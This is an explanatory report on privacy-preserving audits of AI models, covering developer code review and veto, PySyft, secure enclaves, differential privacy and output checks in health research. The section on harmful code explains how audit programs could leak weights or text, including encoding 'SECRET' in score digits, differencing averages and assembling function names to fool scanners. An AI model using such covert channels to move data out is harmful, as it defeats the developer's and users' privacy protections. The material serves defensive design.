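# Developer review and veto of auditor code in privacy-preserving AI audits

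## Why an AI developer sees the auditor's code before it runs

In an AI audit, an outside auditor examines an AI system built by a company, the developer. The auditor may be a researcher, a private evaluator or a government institute. Auditors ask whether a model gives dangerous answers, whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, or what text the developer trained it on. In a privacy-preserving audit, they answer these questions without holding the model or the data. Usually the auditor writes a program and sends it to the developer, which reads it and decides whether it may run.

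In 2024 three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over its use of books. They needed to know what was in the text Anthropic had used for training, but Anthropic kept that text in its own possession. Lawyers for the two sides, Gillotte and Nath, agreed in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) that the writers' experts could search the data on a computer with no internet connection, at the company's San Francisco office or another secure place it chose. An auditor with the same question would meet the same reluctance, and most auditors don't have a court behind them as the writers did.

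AI developers are reluctant to disclose their data for commercial and privacy reasons. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* puts the cost of assembling training data at up to tens of millions of dollars and warns that disclosure could help competitors. OpenAI has fought demands for records of users' conversations on grounds of user privacy.

### Older ways in

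Publishing the model and its data would let anyone, including the auditor, run any test, but the developer would permanently lose control of both. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a tutorial from a nonprofit that writes audit software, rules out publication for most commercial systems. A confidentiality agreement does little to stop a recipient from misusing a copy.

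Inspecting the copy on site keeps it in the building. Under the Anthropic rules, visitors had to leave phones and drives outside, sign a log each day and, after the first inspection, give five business days' notice of the next. The computer came with Python and four common packages for handling data and text. Anyone who wanted another tool had to send it to Anthropic at least five days ahead, and Anthropic could object. Visitors could take notes, and Anthropic's lawyers were not allowed to read them.

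Inspecting data on a developer's premises is slow. Authors suing OpenAI in a separate case saw training data in a secure room at its headquarters, the first such viewing the company had allowed, according to Futurism. Sterne Kessler recounts that they gave up a search for just one of their works because it was going to take more than six hours. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court eventually ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset under a sealed security protocol. Working on the other side's machines also carries the risk of losing work. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* describes newspapers that had to start over after a loss of data.

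With a fixed query interface, nobody has to travel. The developer builds a web service that answers a set list of questions, or that passes prompts to the model and returns its replies. This is inexpensive when many researchers want the same thing. However, the developer must pay for new engineering to support each new kind of question, and an auditor who wants to search training data cannot do so if nobody built that function. Most outside assessments have even less access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened the bad results.

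Tests of a model's behavior involve a second secret, the auditor's test prompts. Many evaluators keep these private because a model trained on the questions scores too well. Sending the prompts through the developer's interface reveals them to the developer in plain text. Developers can promise not to log them, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaks can be accidental. It cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

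In the reverse arrangement, the developer would give the auditor the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Some tests, such as those that probe a model's internal activity, need the weights anyway. But developers invest enormous sums in weights, and losing them would be dangerous, so few outsiders ever get them. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a test could stay secret.

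The remaining option is for the developer to search the data itself. OpenAI proposed this in October 2025, when the New York Times and other plaintiffs sought 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The company offered to run search terms over them and produce only the matches. A magistrate judge instead ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the problem from the plaintiffs' side was that whoever controls the search tool and the matching rules also controls what anyone else can verify.

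In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that for two years it had misrepresented its ability to search its own datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also allege that OpenAI concealed its tools for doing so (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI had not commented when O'Brien and Noveck's story appeared, and the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Whatever the court decides, an auditor has good reason to want to write its own search.

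### Sending the code to the data

OpenMined proposes keeping the data in place and sending the auditor's program to it. The developer loads the data onto a server along with a mock asset, which has the same size, columns and types but invented contents. The auditor downloads the mock asset, writes a program that works on it, and submits a request containing the program (the audit code), its stated purpose, and the rules for its inputs and outputs. If the developer approves the request, the code runs on the real data and the auditor receives the result.

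Audit code can be very short. OpenMined's example is a few lines of Python that run logged replies from GPT-2, an early language model, through a ready-made toxicity detector and return the scores. For the writers' question, the code might search for long passages from listed titles and return a single count.

Privacy-preserving audits are appealing because the auditor can ask almost any question while seeing almost nothing beyond the answer. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) compares ordinary inspection to a bag search and this kind to a sniffer dog, which finds the drugs without revealing anything else in the bag. On this argument, the developer's hard decision is now whether a particular question deserves an answer, rather than whether to trust the researcher. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, agreed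 to work with OpenMined on evaluations in which data, models or tests must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

An auditor who never sees the data can't be sure it is the right data. In OpenMined's simplest setup, the auditor trusts the developer on this. A commitment makes cheating harder. It is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, and altering the file changes the hash. If the developer gives the auditor the hash in advance, it cannot later swap or trim the file unnoticed, though it could still have picked the wrong file to begin with.

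Hashes also offer a fast way to check whether a dataset contains a particular book. Sterne Kessler suggests that a company could produce an index of hashes for every work in its dataset, and a plaintiff could compare a book against it. But an ordinary hash catches only exact copies, since moving even a line break changes the hash. This is one reason an auditor might prefer custom code.

A secure enclave protects the audit while it runs. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents neither the machine's operator nor the cloud provider can read, because the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Both sides can therefore put secrets into it, the developer its model and the auditor its test prompts. Before they do, they check an attestation, a hardware-signed report of exactly which software the enclave is running. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection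 fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, or if the secret keys inside the chip leak.

Developers review an auditor's code before it runs because an enclave doesn't protect data from harmful software running inside it. An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless, and the program could copy the training data out of the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* illustrates this with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. An enclave solves the puzzle, provided both have read the program that compares the two numbers, announces the winner and deletes everything. In an audit, the program is longer and the auditor wrote it, so the developer wants to read it first, although newer tools can hide parts of the code while certifying that those parts call only pre-approved functions.

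Harmless code can still return a revealing answer. Differential privacy limits one form of this by adding random noise to results. Its standard definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where ε is a number fixed in advance and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 0.5, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65. For a simple count, the usual noise at that setting shifts the answer by two on average. A count of 40,000 medical records comes through practically unharmed. A count of one is lost in the noise, and "is this book in there?" is a question about a count of one.

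So the technique suits questions about large groups but works badly for the three writers. It also does little for a company whose secret is itself a total, such as the share of its training data that is computer code. No amount of noise aimed at hiding single records will hide that figure, so someone who knows it is secret has to notice that the request would reveal it.

The general idea behind these systems is structured transparency, which Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) define in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* as enforcing rules, set beforehand, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. They divide the problem into five parts, which the tools above fit fairly well. Input privacy keeps the data hidden during a computation, as an enclave does. Output privacy, which differential privacy provides, stops the recipient from working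 backward from the answer. Input verification shows that the data is what it should be, and output verification shows that the right computation took place; commitments and attestations help with these. Flow governance determines who can change or stop the arrangement. For this last part, the paper mostly offers tools rather than settling who should have that control, and it warns that those who design an "ideal" flow of information may have different ideals from everyone else.

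### Five powers that go by the name of approval

So far flow governance has mostly meant the developer's consent. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that in OpenMined's deployments up to that point, model owners could approve or deny every research question. "Approve" is a loose word for this, since it runs together powers that a developer could hold separately:

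- To read the code. In a trial with the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code but not the biology questions that the code fed to the model. Reading stops nothing by itself, though it does show the developer what the auditor is after.
- To ask for changes. OpenMined expects developers to suggest refinements before they approve. A suggestion may repair a leak or a bug, and it may also narrow the question.
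- To delay. The joint stipulation gave Anthropic five business days to answer a request for printed extracts, and the parties three more to discuss any objection.
- To refuse, which is the veto. Anthropic's objections under the stipulation could end up before a judge. In the software systems, code that lacks the developer's approval simply does not run.
- To edit or hold back the published result.

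Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Power over publication applies once a finding exists, so an auditor whose report the developer has cut still knows what it contained, whereas a veto over the auditor's code can prevent the finding from being made. This distinction is less clear in OpenMined's tutorial, where the developer runs the code on the real log and looks at the result before releasing it, and so can refuse a request because it dislikes the answer.

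There is a decent case for letting the developer read the auditor's code and even refuse to run it, because its engineers know which file names would identify a supplier and which totals a rival would pay for. An outside reviewer would have to learn those secrets to guard them, and someone would then have to watch the reviewer. Trask and colleagues called this the recursive oversight problem in 2020. But the developer is also the party under suspicion. If the auditor's code counts pirated books, the engineers best able to judge whether it leaks a trade secret may also want to block it, because their employer would have to explain the count.

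## How a request is submitted, approved and run

PySyft is OpenMined's free Python library for sending code to data. In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs PySyft on its own server and alone decides which code may run. If the auditor also has secrets, such as unpublished test prompts, the two sides can run PySyft inside a secure enclave, where both must approve the code.

### One server, one approval

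The developer first loads a real and a mock version of each asset. An outside researcher who logs in can access only the mock, while the developer can read, change or delete either, according to OpenMined's *Datasets & Assets (.datasets)*. A more cautious developer can use two unconnected servers, one that outsiders can access and that holds only mocks, and one that holds the real data. In that setup, the developer's staff transfer the auditor's code to the second server and bring back the result.

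Suppose an auditor wants to know how many documents in a training set contain passages from three books. After downloading the mock, the auditor could file a request like this:

```python
@sy.syft_function(
    input_policy=sy.ExactMatch(data=training_set),
    output_policy=sy.OutputPolicyExecuteOnce())
def count_documents(data):
    passages = ["passage from book 1", "from book 2", "from book 3"]
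    hits = 0
    for text in data["text"]:
        if any(p in text for p in passages):
            hits += 1
    return hits

client.code.request_code_execution(count_documents)
```

The first three lines attach the rules. ExactMatch ties the code to one named asset, so an auditor can't get approval for a harmless dataset and then run the program on a sensitive one. OutputPolicyExecuteOnce allows a single run. Every code request has to state at least the asset and the number of runs, as OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)* explains. Developers can program further rules, such as allowing only totals to leave the server, but PySyft doesn't supply these ready-made. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* still treats human review of the code as necessary.

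The function under the rules does the counting, and it has to be self-contained. OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* tells auditors to define every variable and helper inside the function and to import any packages there too. This is needed for the code to work on a remote machine, but it also gives the reviewer the whole program in one place, except for the contents of imported packages. In the toxicity example from OpenMined's 2023 tutorial, a single line loads an entire trained classifier, and a reviewer would have to look elsewhere to find out what that classifier does.

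Before submitting the request, the auditor tests the code on the mock, either on a laptop or on a temporary server that imitates the developer's. This catches crashes and misspelled column names. It shows little else for the book search, because the mock's text is invented and the program would return zero whether or not its matching worked. To test the matching, the auditor would have to add a passage that should match to a private copy of the mock and see whether the count went up.

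The last line of the example files the request with the status "pending". When the reviewer opens it, PySyft shows the auditor's name, email address and institution, the time of filing, the asset the code would use and the full code, which here includes the three passages. If the auditor filed the request as part of a project, the reviewer can also read a description of its purpose. Only the developer's side can approve or deny the request.

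OpenMined's *Part 4* illustrates the review with a medical example. A researcher wants to train a small model on a cancer center's patient data. The reviewer reads the code, compares it with the stated purpose and looks for anything malicious, then runs it on the mock data. The model scores 67% on the data it trained on and 59% on the rest. These scores match the researcher's exactly because the researcher fixed the random numbers in advance. The reviewer then runs the same code on the real data, where the scores are 99% and 97%, and only then approves the request.

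If a developer followed this order for the book search, the auditor might never find out that the developer had seen the count before deciding. PySyft logs each change in a request's status, but a trial run doesn't change the status, so the log would show only a wait and then a decision.

The developer approves or denies a request with a one-line command, and a denial can include a reason. The sample reason in OpenMined's guide, "This imposes privacy risks", would not tell most auditors what to change. They would still have to change the code before resubmitting it, because PySyft rejects a second request for code that is already on file.

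Once the developer approves, the auditor calls the function and receives the result on the real data. If the setup uses two separate servers, the auditor can only collect the output that the developer's staff brought back. OpenMined's 2023 tutorial took a shortcut: the developer approved a request by depositing a result it had already computed, which requires the auditor to trust that the developer deposited the right one.

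### Dailymotion and LinkedIn

The first outside researchers to use PySyft on social media companies' data did so because of the Christchurch Call. New Zealand and France started the Call after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the killing on Facebook. The governments and internet companies that joined promised, among other things, to examine whether recommendation algorithms steer people toward extremist content. That meant letting outsiders study the algorithms, and the companies had the usual worries about privacy and trade secrets.

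In the pilots, which ended in November 2023, four outside researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent code to LinkedIn and to Dailymotion, a French video platform. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn made about 70 million records available and Dailymotion about 10 million. Each LinkedIn record described the post at the top of one user's feed in one session, according to OpenDP, the project whose privacy software the researchers used. One researcher went first and collected basic statistics for the others to build on.

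Wagh and colleagues report that the two companies controlled the results differently. LinkedIn required differential privacy, with a limit on total disclosure that its data managers set and PySyft enforced. At Dailymotion, a data governance team manually reviewed and approved every query. But *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques, describes differential privacy as a guarantee on all queries at both companies. Wagh and colleagues are more specific about Dailymotion and probably right about the manual review, although they also mention calculating one Dailymotion statistic with differential privacy.

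In the best-documented study, the researchers proposed to Dailymotion a comparison of how suggestive a video was with how heavily the platform recommended it. They sent the code and an explanation of the method, and Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the study to run. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues add that the main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness, while two smaller ones recommended only videos in the lower half of the scale. They take this as a sign that Dailymotion was separating content deliberately, to protect advertisers or satisfy regulators, though the data can't confirm a motive.

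All of this depends on a suggestiveness score that Dailymotion calculates itself from signals of sexual and violent content. If the score missed some kinds of video, the researchers' code would have missed them too, and nobody who saw only the totals could have noticed.

Dailymotion also allowed a less flattering result. Its main algorithm gave 75% of recommendations to the top 10% of videos, compared with 25% for the top 10% on LinkedIn. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal shares and 1 when one item gets everything, was 0.68 for Dailymotion and 0.31 for LinkedIn. The comparison is rough because the LinkedIn data covered only the first post in each session. Still, the result is some evidence that Dailymotion's reviewers weren't approving only questions that made the company look good.

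At LinkedIn, the mock data was smaller than the real dataset, and its values followed a neat bell curve with few outliers, whereas the real values had long tails and many outliers. Analyses that worked on the mock data therefore ran into problems on the real data. The researchers had to learn what the real data looked like by sending one request after another, and where a person reads every request, each extra attempt requires another review.

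The evidence that this worked comes largely from the people who made the software. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* credits the technical report on the pilots to Chen, Bandy, Buckley and Bhatia. All four list OpenMined as their affiliation in Wagh and colleagues' paper.

### A search through training data

The Christchurch pilots used records of what algorithms had recommended. A demonstration by OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, was closer to the book search. EleutherAI played the developer and held a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had contributed a confidential set with a lot of material about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These were fairly harmless substitutes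 for the pathogens a real safety audit would look for.

The auditor wrote a keyword search on mock data and submitted it, and EleutherAI could approve it or ask for changes. The search used a standard score called TF-IDF, which is high when a word is frequent in one document and rare in the others. Because the organizers knew which documents contained the sensitive material, they could grade the search:

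| Search term | Recall | Precision | Portion of the dataset flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |
| Subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. So about one in nine of the documents returned for "RSV" was relevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. The search for "subtilis" did better, probably because people write the name in fewer ways. The search was good enough for EleutherAI, which only wanted to know whether the material was present.

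A real auditor wouldn't have the correct answers to check against. They would see only the number of flagged documents, and couldn't tell a search that was right four times out of five from one that was right one time in nine. EleutherAI therefore calls it crucial that auditors measure their code's performance before they submit it.

EleutherAI's staff reviewed the roughly 60 flagged documents before anything went back, and the auditor received only a summary. This protects the documents' contents but prevents the auditor from seeing why the search went wrong. EleutherAI suggests that a developer might release a small sample to help the auditor find out. The project left a harder problem for later work, which is how the auditor can be sure that the code ran as written and on the promised data.

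### When both sides have to approve

The enclave version of PySyft addresses half of that problem because it can show which software ran. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in *Double Blind Evals*.

Either the developer or the auditor rents an enclave from a cloud provider and starts PySyft in it. Both sides then request the enclave's attestation and check it. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange mocks. The developer uploads the model and the code that operates it, and the auditor uploads the test prompts and the code that scores the replies. Each side reads the other's code, parts of which may be hidden, and sends its approval. PySyft runs the code only when it has both approvals, so the auditor can also veto the code that operates the model. PySyft then releases the result to one side or both, as they arranged when they submitted the code.

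The attestation works as a chain. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up through the operating system to PySyft. The chip signs a report of these hashes. The design calls for software that anyone can rebuild from public source code into an exact copy, so that whoever rebuilds it knows which hashes to expect. Each side also sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the signed report, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. The lowest layers are secret code belonging to the chip's manufacturer, AMD or Intel, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer for those layers.

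Both sides check the attestation before any audit code arrives, so it identifies PySyft and everything beneath it, but not the audit code. PySyft blocks any code that lacks two approvals. The assurance that only the approved code ran therefore depends on PySyft working correctly, and a serious bug in any layer could undo that assurance.

Only the host, the side that started the enclave, can switch it off. The host can't read what is inside or change the code. If the developer is the host, it can still stop a run it has already approved.

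Being able to shut down an enclave gives the developer less power than it has on its own server, where it can see the answer first. In an enclave, the developer doesn't have the auditor's prompts, so it can't run the test beforehand. If the result goes only to the auditor, the developer would have to shut the enclave down without knowing whether the result was good or bad, and the auditor would notice. The auditor or an outside company can also host the enclave, in which case the developer can't shut it down.

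### The 2024 test with Anthropic

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report the first test of two-party approval, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Each organization set up its own PySyft server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support secure enclaves. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 as a substitute for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers.

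A researcher from either side could write the evaluation using the mocks and submit it with three sets of rules, covering inputs, outputs and the conditions for running it. Reviewers at both organizations then read the code and the rules. They could also check the attestation themselves and consult a shared log of all project activity. Once satisfied, they signed the code. The enclave received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, returned the result to the researcher who had started the run, and shut down.

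Agreeing on this computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest talking, reading and approving. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues don't find the computing time very interesting, since better engineering would shorten it, and they call for research into avoiding the half hour of agreement. Beers and Toner, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give a looser figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation once the model and dataset were in the enclave. The two figures don't strictly conflict, but the 28 minutes is the better one to use because it comes from the people who ran the test.

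Neither figure covers the preparation, in which both organizations had to set up servers, open their firewalls to each other and get internal permission. The organizers said they meant to assess how long getting permission took, but their account gives no number.

Half an hour is also probably too low an estimate for a serious audit, because neither side in the test had secrets to protect. GPT-2 and the biology questions were both public, and *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that the 2024 test did not protect either organization's proprietary assets. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, though not the dataset, and the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would be unlikely to allow with an unreleased model. A reviewer protecting a real trade secret would read more slowly and raise more objections. In 2026, however, Trask and colleagues put a commercial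 model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, through a similar process.

The developers in all these pilots also volunteered. Dailymotion and LinkedIn opened real data to questions they could have turned down, and Anthropic's staff helped write the account of the 2024 test. Their conduct is little evidence of how a developer would review code whose results it expected to be embarrassing. Beers and Toner, who are enthusiastic about the technology, expect many companies to be less willing, and they want legislation that could make developers accept important research they would rather decline.

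## What the developer's review must catch, and which checks can be automatic

Audit code runs on a computer that holds the developer's model or data. Without other safeguards, it can do anything there that the developer's own software can do. OpenMined's *Review Code Request* therefore asks reviewers to assess both privacy (what the result would reveal) and security (whether the code is malicious). Even a trial run on the mock executes the auditor's program, and PySyft warns the reviewer at that point that the code could be unsafe.

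### What harmful or careless code can do

A program that can read a model's weights, its training text or users' conversations can also copy them. It could send the copies over a network, save them for later collection, or disguise them as results. It could also delete files, fill the disk or install software that remains after the audit.

Code can do some of this by accident. An auditor may forget to remove a line that prints sample records, or the program may crash and return an error message containing the record it was processing.

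*Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes "capability reconstruction" as a risk besides outright theft of a model. Someone learns enough about a company's training methods and data to build a similar model, which could take far less information than a copy of the weights. Even the size of the weights can be sensitive, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Companies also face outside pressure to guard their models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes a growing number of statements that treat weight security as a national security issue.

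The danger remains even if the auditor is honest, because someone could steal the auditor's login details or the auditor could make a mistake. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

RUSI acknowledges that some of the threats it lists are hypothetical and that its examples don't necessarily come from audits. The closest example is LLaMA, but Meta had given out copies of the model, which sending code to the data avoids. Still, nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a developer has good reason to guard against a kind of theft that may not have happened yet.

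### How much fits in an answer

If a result can take N different values, it carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, has 101 possible values and carries at most about 6.7 bits. An unrounded number usually takes up 64 bits, even if the auditor needs far fewer.

| Result | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
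| One score from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimals | 6.7 bits |
| A count of matches among 200,000 documents | 17.6 bits |
| A thousand scores, rounded to two decimals | 832 bytes |
| A thousand unrounded 64-bit numbers | 8,000 bytes |

If the developer keeps results small, the weights of a large model can't be copied out through them. GLM-5.1, for example, has about 744 billion weights, so a copy at one byte per weight would take up 744 billion bytes. A thief who took 8,000 bytes at a time would need 93 million approved requests.

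Text is much smaller. Eight thousand bytes hold about 1,300 English words, enough for several private conversations, and the text can be disguised as numbers. The result 0.731190503180520 could pass for an average toxicity score, but if 01 stands for A, 02 for B and so on, the digits after 0.731 spell SECRET. A thousand such scores could carry 6,000 letters and still be accurate to three decimals. Rounding them to two decimals would destroy the message.

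Rounding doesn't protect a short secret. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, and 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it.

Two results can also reveal together what neither reveals alone. Suppose a developer's logs show an average of 4.1 flagged conversations per person across 100 users. Another request leaves out one of those users and returns an average of 4.0 across the other 99. The totals are 410 and 396, so the missing user had 14 flagged conversations. In general, if m₁ is the average across n people and m₂ is the average without one of them, that person's value is

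n × m₁ − (n − 1) × m₂

A reviewer who reads either request alone sees an average over about a hundred people, which looks harmless. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to compare the request with earlier ones, perhaps from a different auditor months before. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance*, written for a platform that lets researchers study English health records, calls this secondary disclosure. It warns that the risk is hard to assess because no checker can consider everything already public.

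### How well reviewers spot flaws

Controlled studies of code review give some idea of how much a developer can expect to catch by reading code. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues showed 150 people, most of them software engineers, a code change with two planted flaws. The code leaked sensitive information through an error message and protected passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered broken.

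Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one found the leaking error message and seven found the use of MD5. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the error message (46%) and 25 found MD5 (61%). Groups that also received a security checklist did no better, even when the list was tailored to the two flaws.

The reviewers who knew to look for security problems are the better comparison, since a developer's reviewer would know that too. More than half of them missed the error message, which is very close to the kind of leak that matters in an audit. A developer's staff would have more time and might do better than volunteers whose reward was a five-dollar gift to charity. But these were common mistakes, and a malicious auditor would try to hide the leak.

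AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed serious flaws and commented mainly on style and typing errors. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that three AI reviewers each caught between 85% and 91% of 1,088 bugs planted in open-source software. A developer should use such a reviewer but not rely on it alone to protect the weights.

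Human reviewers may be reading code less closely than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI help, and to 36% for changes written with AI. Better code would also attract fewer comments, so the drop doesn't prove that reviewers have become less careful. But if auditors use AI to write longer programs, developers will probably read each line less closely.

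### Checks that need no reader

Isolating the program protects the developer more than reading its code, however thoroughly. The developer can run it in a sandbox, a sealed environment that has no network connection, gives access to only one asset, and limits memory and running time. The developer can then delete the environment. Enclaves need similar isolation. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's operating system should have no working keyboard, screen or remote login, and that its applications should have little or no ability to send messages out.

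A sandbox stops direct copying and most damage to the computer, regardless of who wrote the code or how well they hid its purpose. The reviewer no longer has to look for network calls, which removes most of the security assessment, although the sandbox may have bugs. The sandbox doesn't stop code from hiding data in the result. It also blocks legitimate programs that download something while running, such as a toxicity test that loads a ready-made classifier. The developer would have to install the classifier beforehand.

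Static analysis scans a program's text without running it, and can reject code that opens files or loads networking software. Meeting notes from TensorFlow (2022) on connecting Google's machine-learning software to PySyft describe a range of approval methods, from manual review to automated checks such as these scans.

Scanners that look for forbidden function names are fairly easy to fool, because a Python program can assemble a name while it runs. Allowing only functions on an approved list is stricter, and also makes it possible to hide parts of the code. Neither kind of scan would catch the SECRET trick, which needs only arithmetic. So if the program already runs in a sandbox, a scan saves the reviewer little further reading, though it can stop bad code before it runs.

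A scanner also can't check code it has no access to. In the 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the engineers found it too hard to rebuild the model's software without Google's proprietary functions, so some of the code was neither inspected nor covered by the approved list. The auditor, a research institute called AVERI, knowingly accepted this. But this was the developer's code, and a developer would probably be less willing to accept unreadable code from an auditor.

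Limits on output are easy to automate. Software can round every number and withhold any result above a set size. The limits have to cover error messages and printed text, or a program could leak data by crashing. The time a program takes can also leak data, which the developer can prevent by releasing all results on a fixed schedule. These limits protect weights and long texts, and they save the reviewer from examining each number for hidden messages. They don't protect short secrets or stop anyone from subtracting one average from another.

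A privacy budget does address subtraction. The software keeps a running total of ε, the number that sets how much noise differential privacy adds, and stops answering once the total reaches a set limit. The ε values of successive answers add up, so two answers at 0.5 together reveal no more about any one record than the definition allows for a single answer at 1. LinkedIn used such a limit in the Christchurch Call pilots.

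In the flagged-conversations example, the software might count no more than 20 per user, so that one person can change the total by at most 20. With ε at 0.5, the usual noise then shifts each total by 40 on average. Anyone who subtracts one total from the other gets an answer that is off by 60 on average, which hides the missing user's 14. The noise mostly affects results for small groups. Noise of 40 shifts an average across 100 users by 0.4, which is a lot when the true figure is 4.1, but it shifts an average across 100,000 users by only 0.0004.

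Where differential privacy fits the question, it reduces the amount of code a reviewer must read more than any other check does, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the auditor's intentions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft*, such tools let a data owner approve some requests automatically and give researchers instant results. But the software must add the noise itself, and the code that sets the privacy budget and releases results must run outside the user's control, according to TensorFlow.

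The software also has to calculate how much one record can change the result. It generally can't do this for an arbitrary Python program, so auditors have to build their questions from a menu of counts, averages and similar operations, which gives up some of the freedom that made custom code attractive. Even then, if the logs store each conversation as a separate record, noise sized for a single record won't hide a user with 300 conversations.

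A budget also doesn't protect a secret total or help the three writers find out whether their books are in the data. A developer that sets the budget can end an audit early by choosing a low limit.

### Output checks in health research

Statistics offices and health data centers have long let researchers analyze records that they may not take away. Before a result leaves, someone checks whether it could identify a person. HBS (2026), a health data service in Northern Ireland, for example, bars tables that contain a count below 10, and researchers must make sure that nobody can calculate a small count from the totals or from another table. A zero is acceptable only if no other number was possible, such as the number of COVID-19 vaccinations given in 2018.

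OpenSAFELY requires researchers to remove results based on counts of seven or fewer, according to its *Applying statistical disclosure control*. Its *Permitted outputs policy* also forbids results that identify a doctor, a medical practice or a small area. The platform began to require rounding as well after finding that removing small counts wasn't enough to prevent secondary disclosure. For example, rounding 1,203 and 1,204 to the nearest five turns both into 1,205, which hides the difference of one person. But 1,202 and 1,203 become 1,200 and 1,205, so someone who knows that the two groups differ by one person could still infer that the original counts differ by one.

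Researchers first check their own results and explain what each file shows. Two trained checkers then review each file independently and can approve it, reject it or approve it subject to changes (Bennett Institute, *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service*, 2023). The median request contained five files (Bennett Institute, *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service*, 2023). Most checks take less than half an hour, and researchers usually wait less than a week (Bennett Institute, *Output checking helps to keep private data safe*, 2025).

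Software can enforce minimum counts, rounding and file size limits, but some of the review is harder to automate. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) contrasts fixed rules with its checkers' approach, which treats rules as guidelines and considers context. The flexible approach takes longer and requires trained staff, but it lets more useful results through. One aim of Safe Researcher Training's course for checkers (2025) is understanding "the subjectivity of the process". The Bennett Institute's *Exploring automated output checking with OpenSAFELY* (2021) lists open questions about automation, including how to check complicated statistical results and how to handle risks that build up across studies.

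An AI developer could use output checks to replace much of the code review that protects individuals' privacy, because a checker can judge a table of counts without studying the program that produced it. Output checks don't stop a program from sending data out while it runs, so the developer would still need a sandbox. The checker also has to trust the researcher's account of what the numbers mean.

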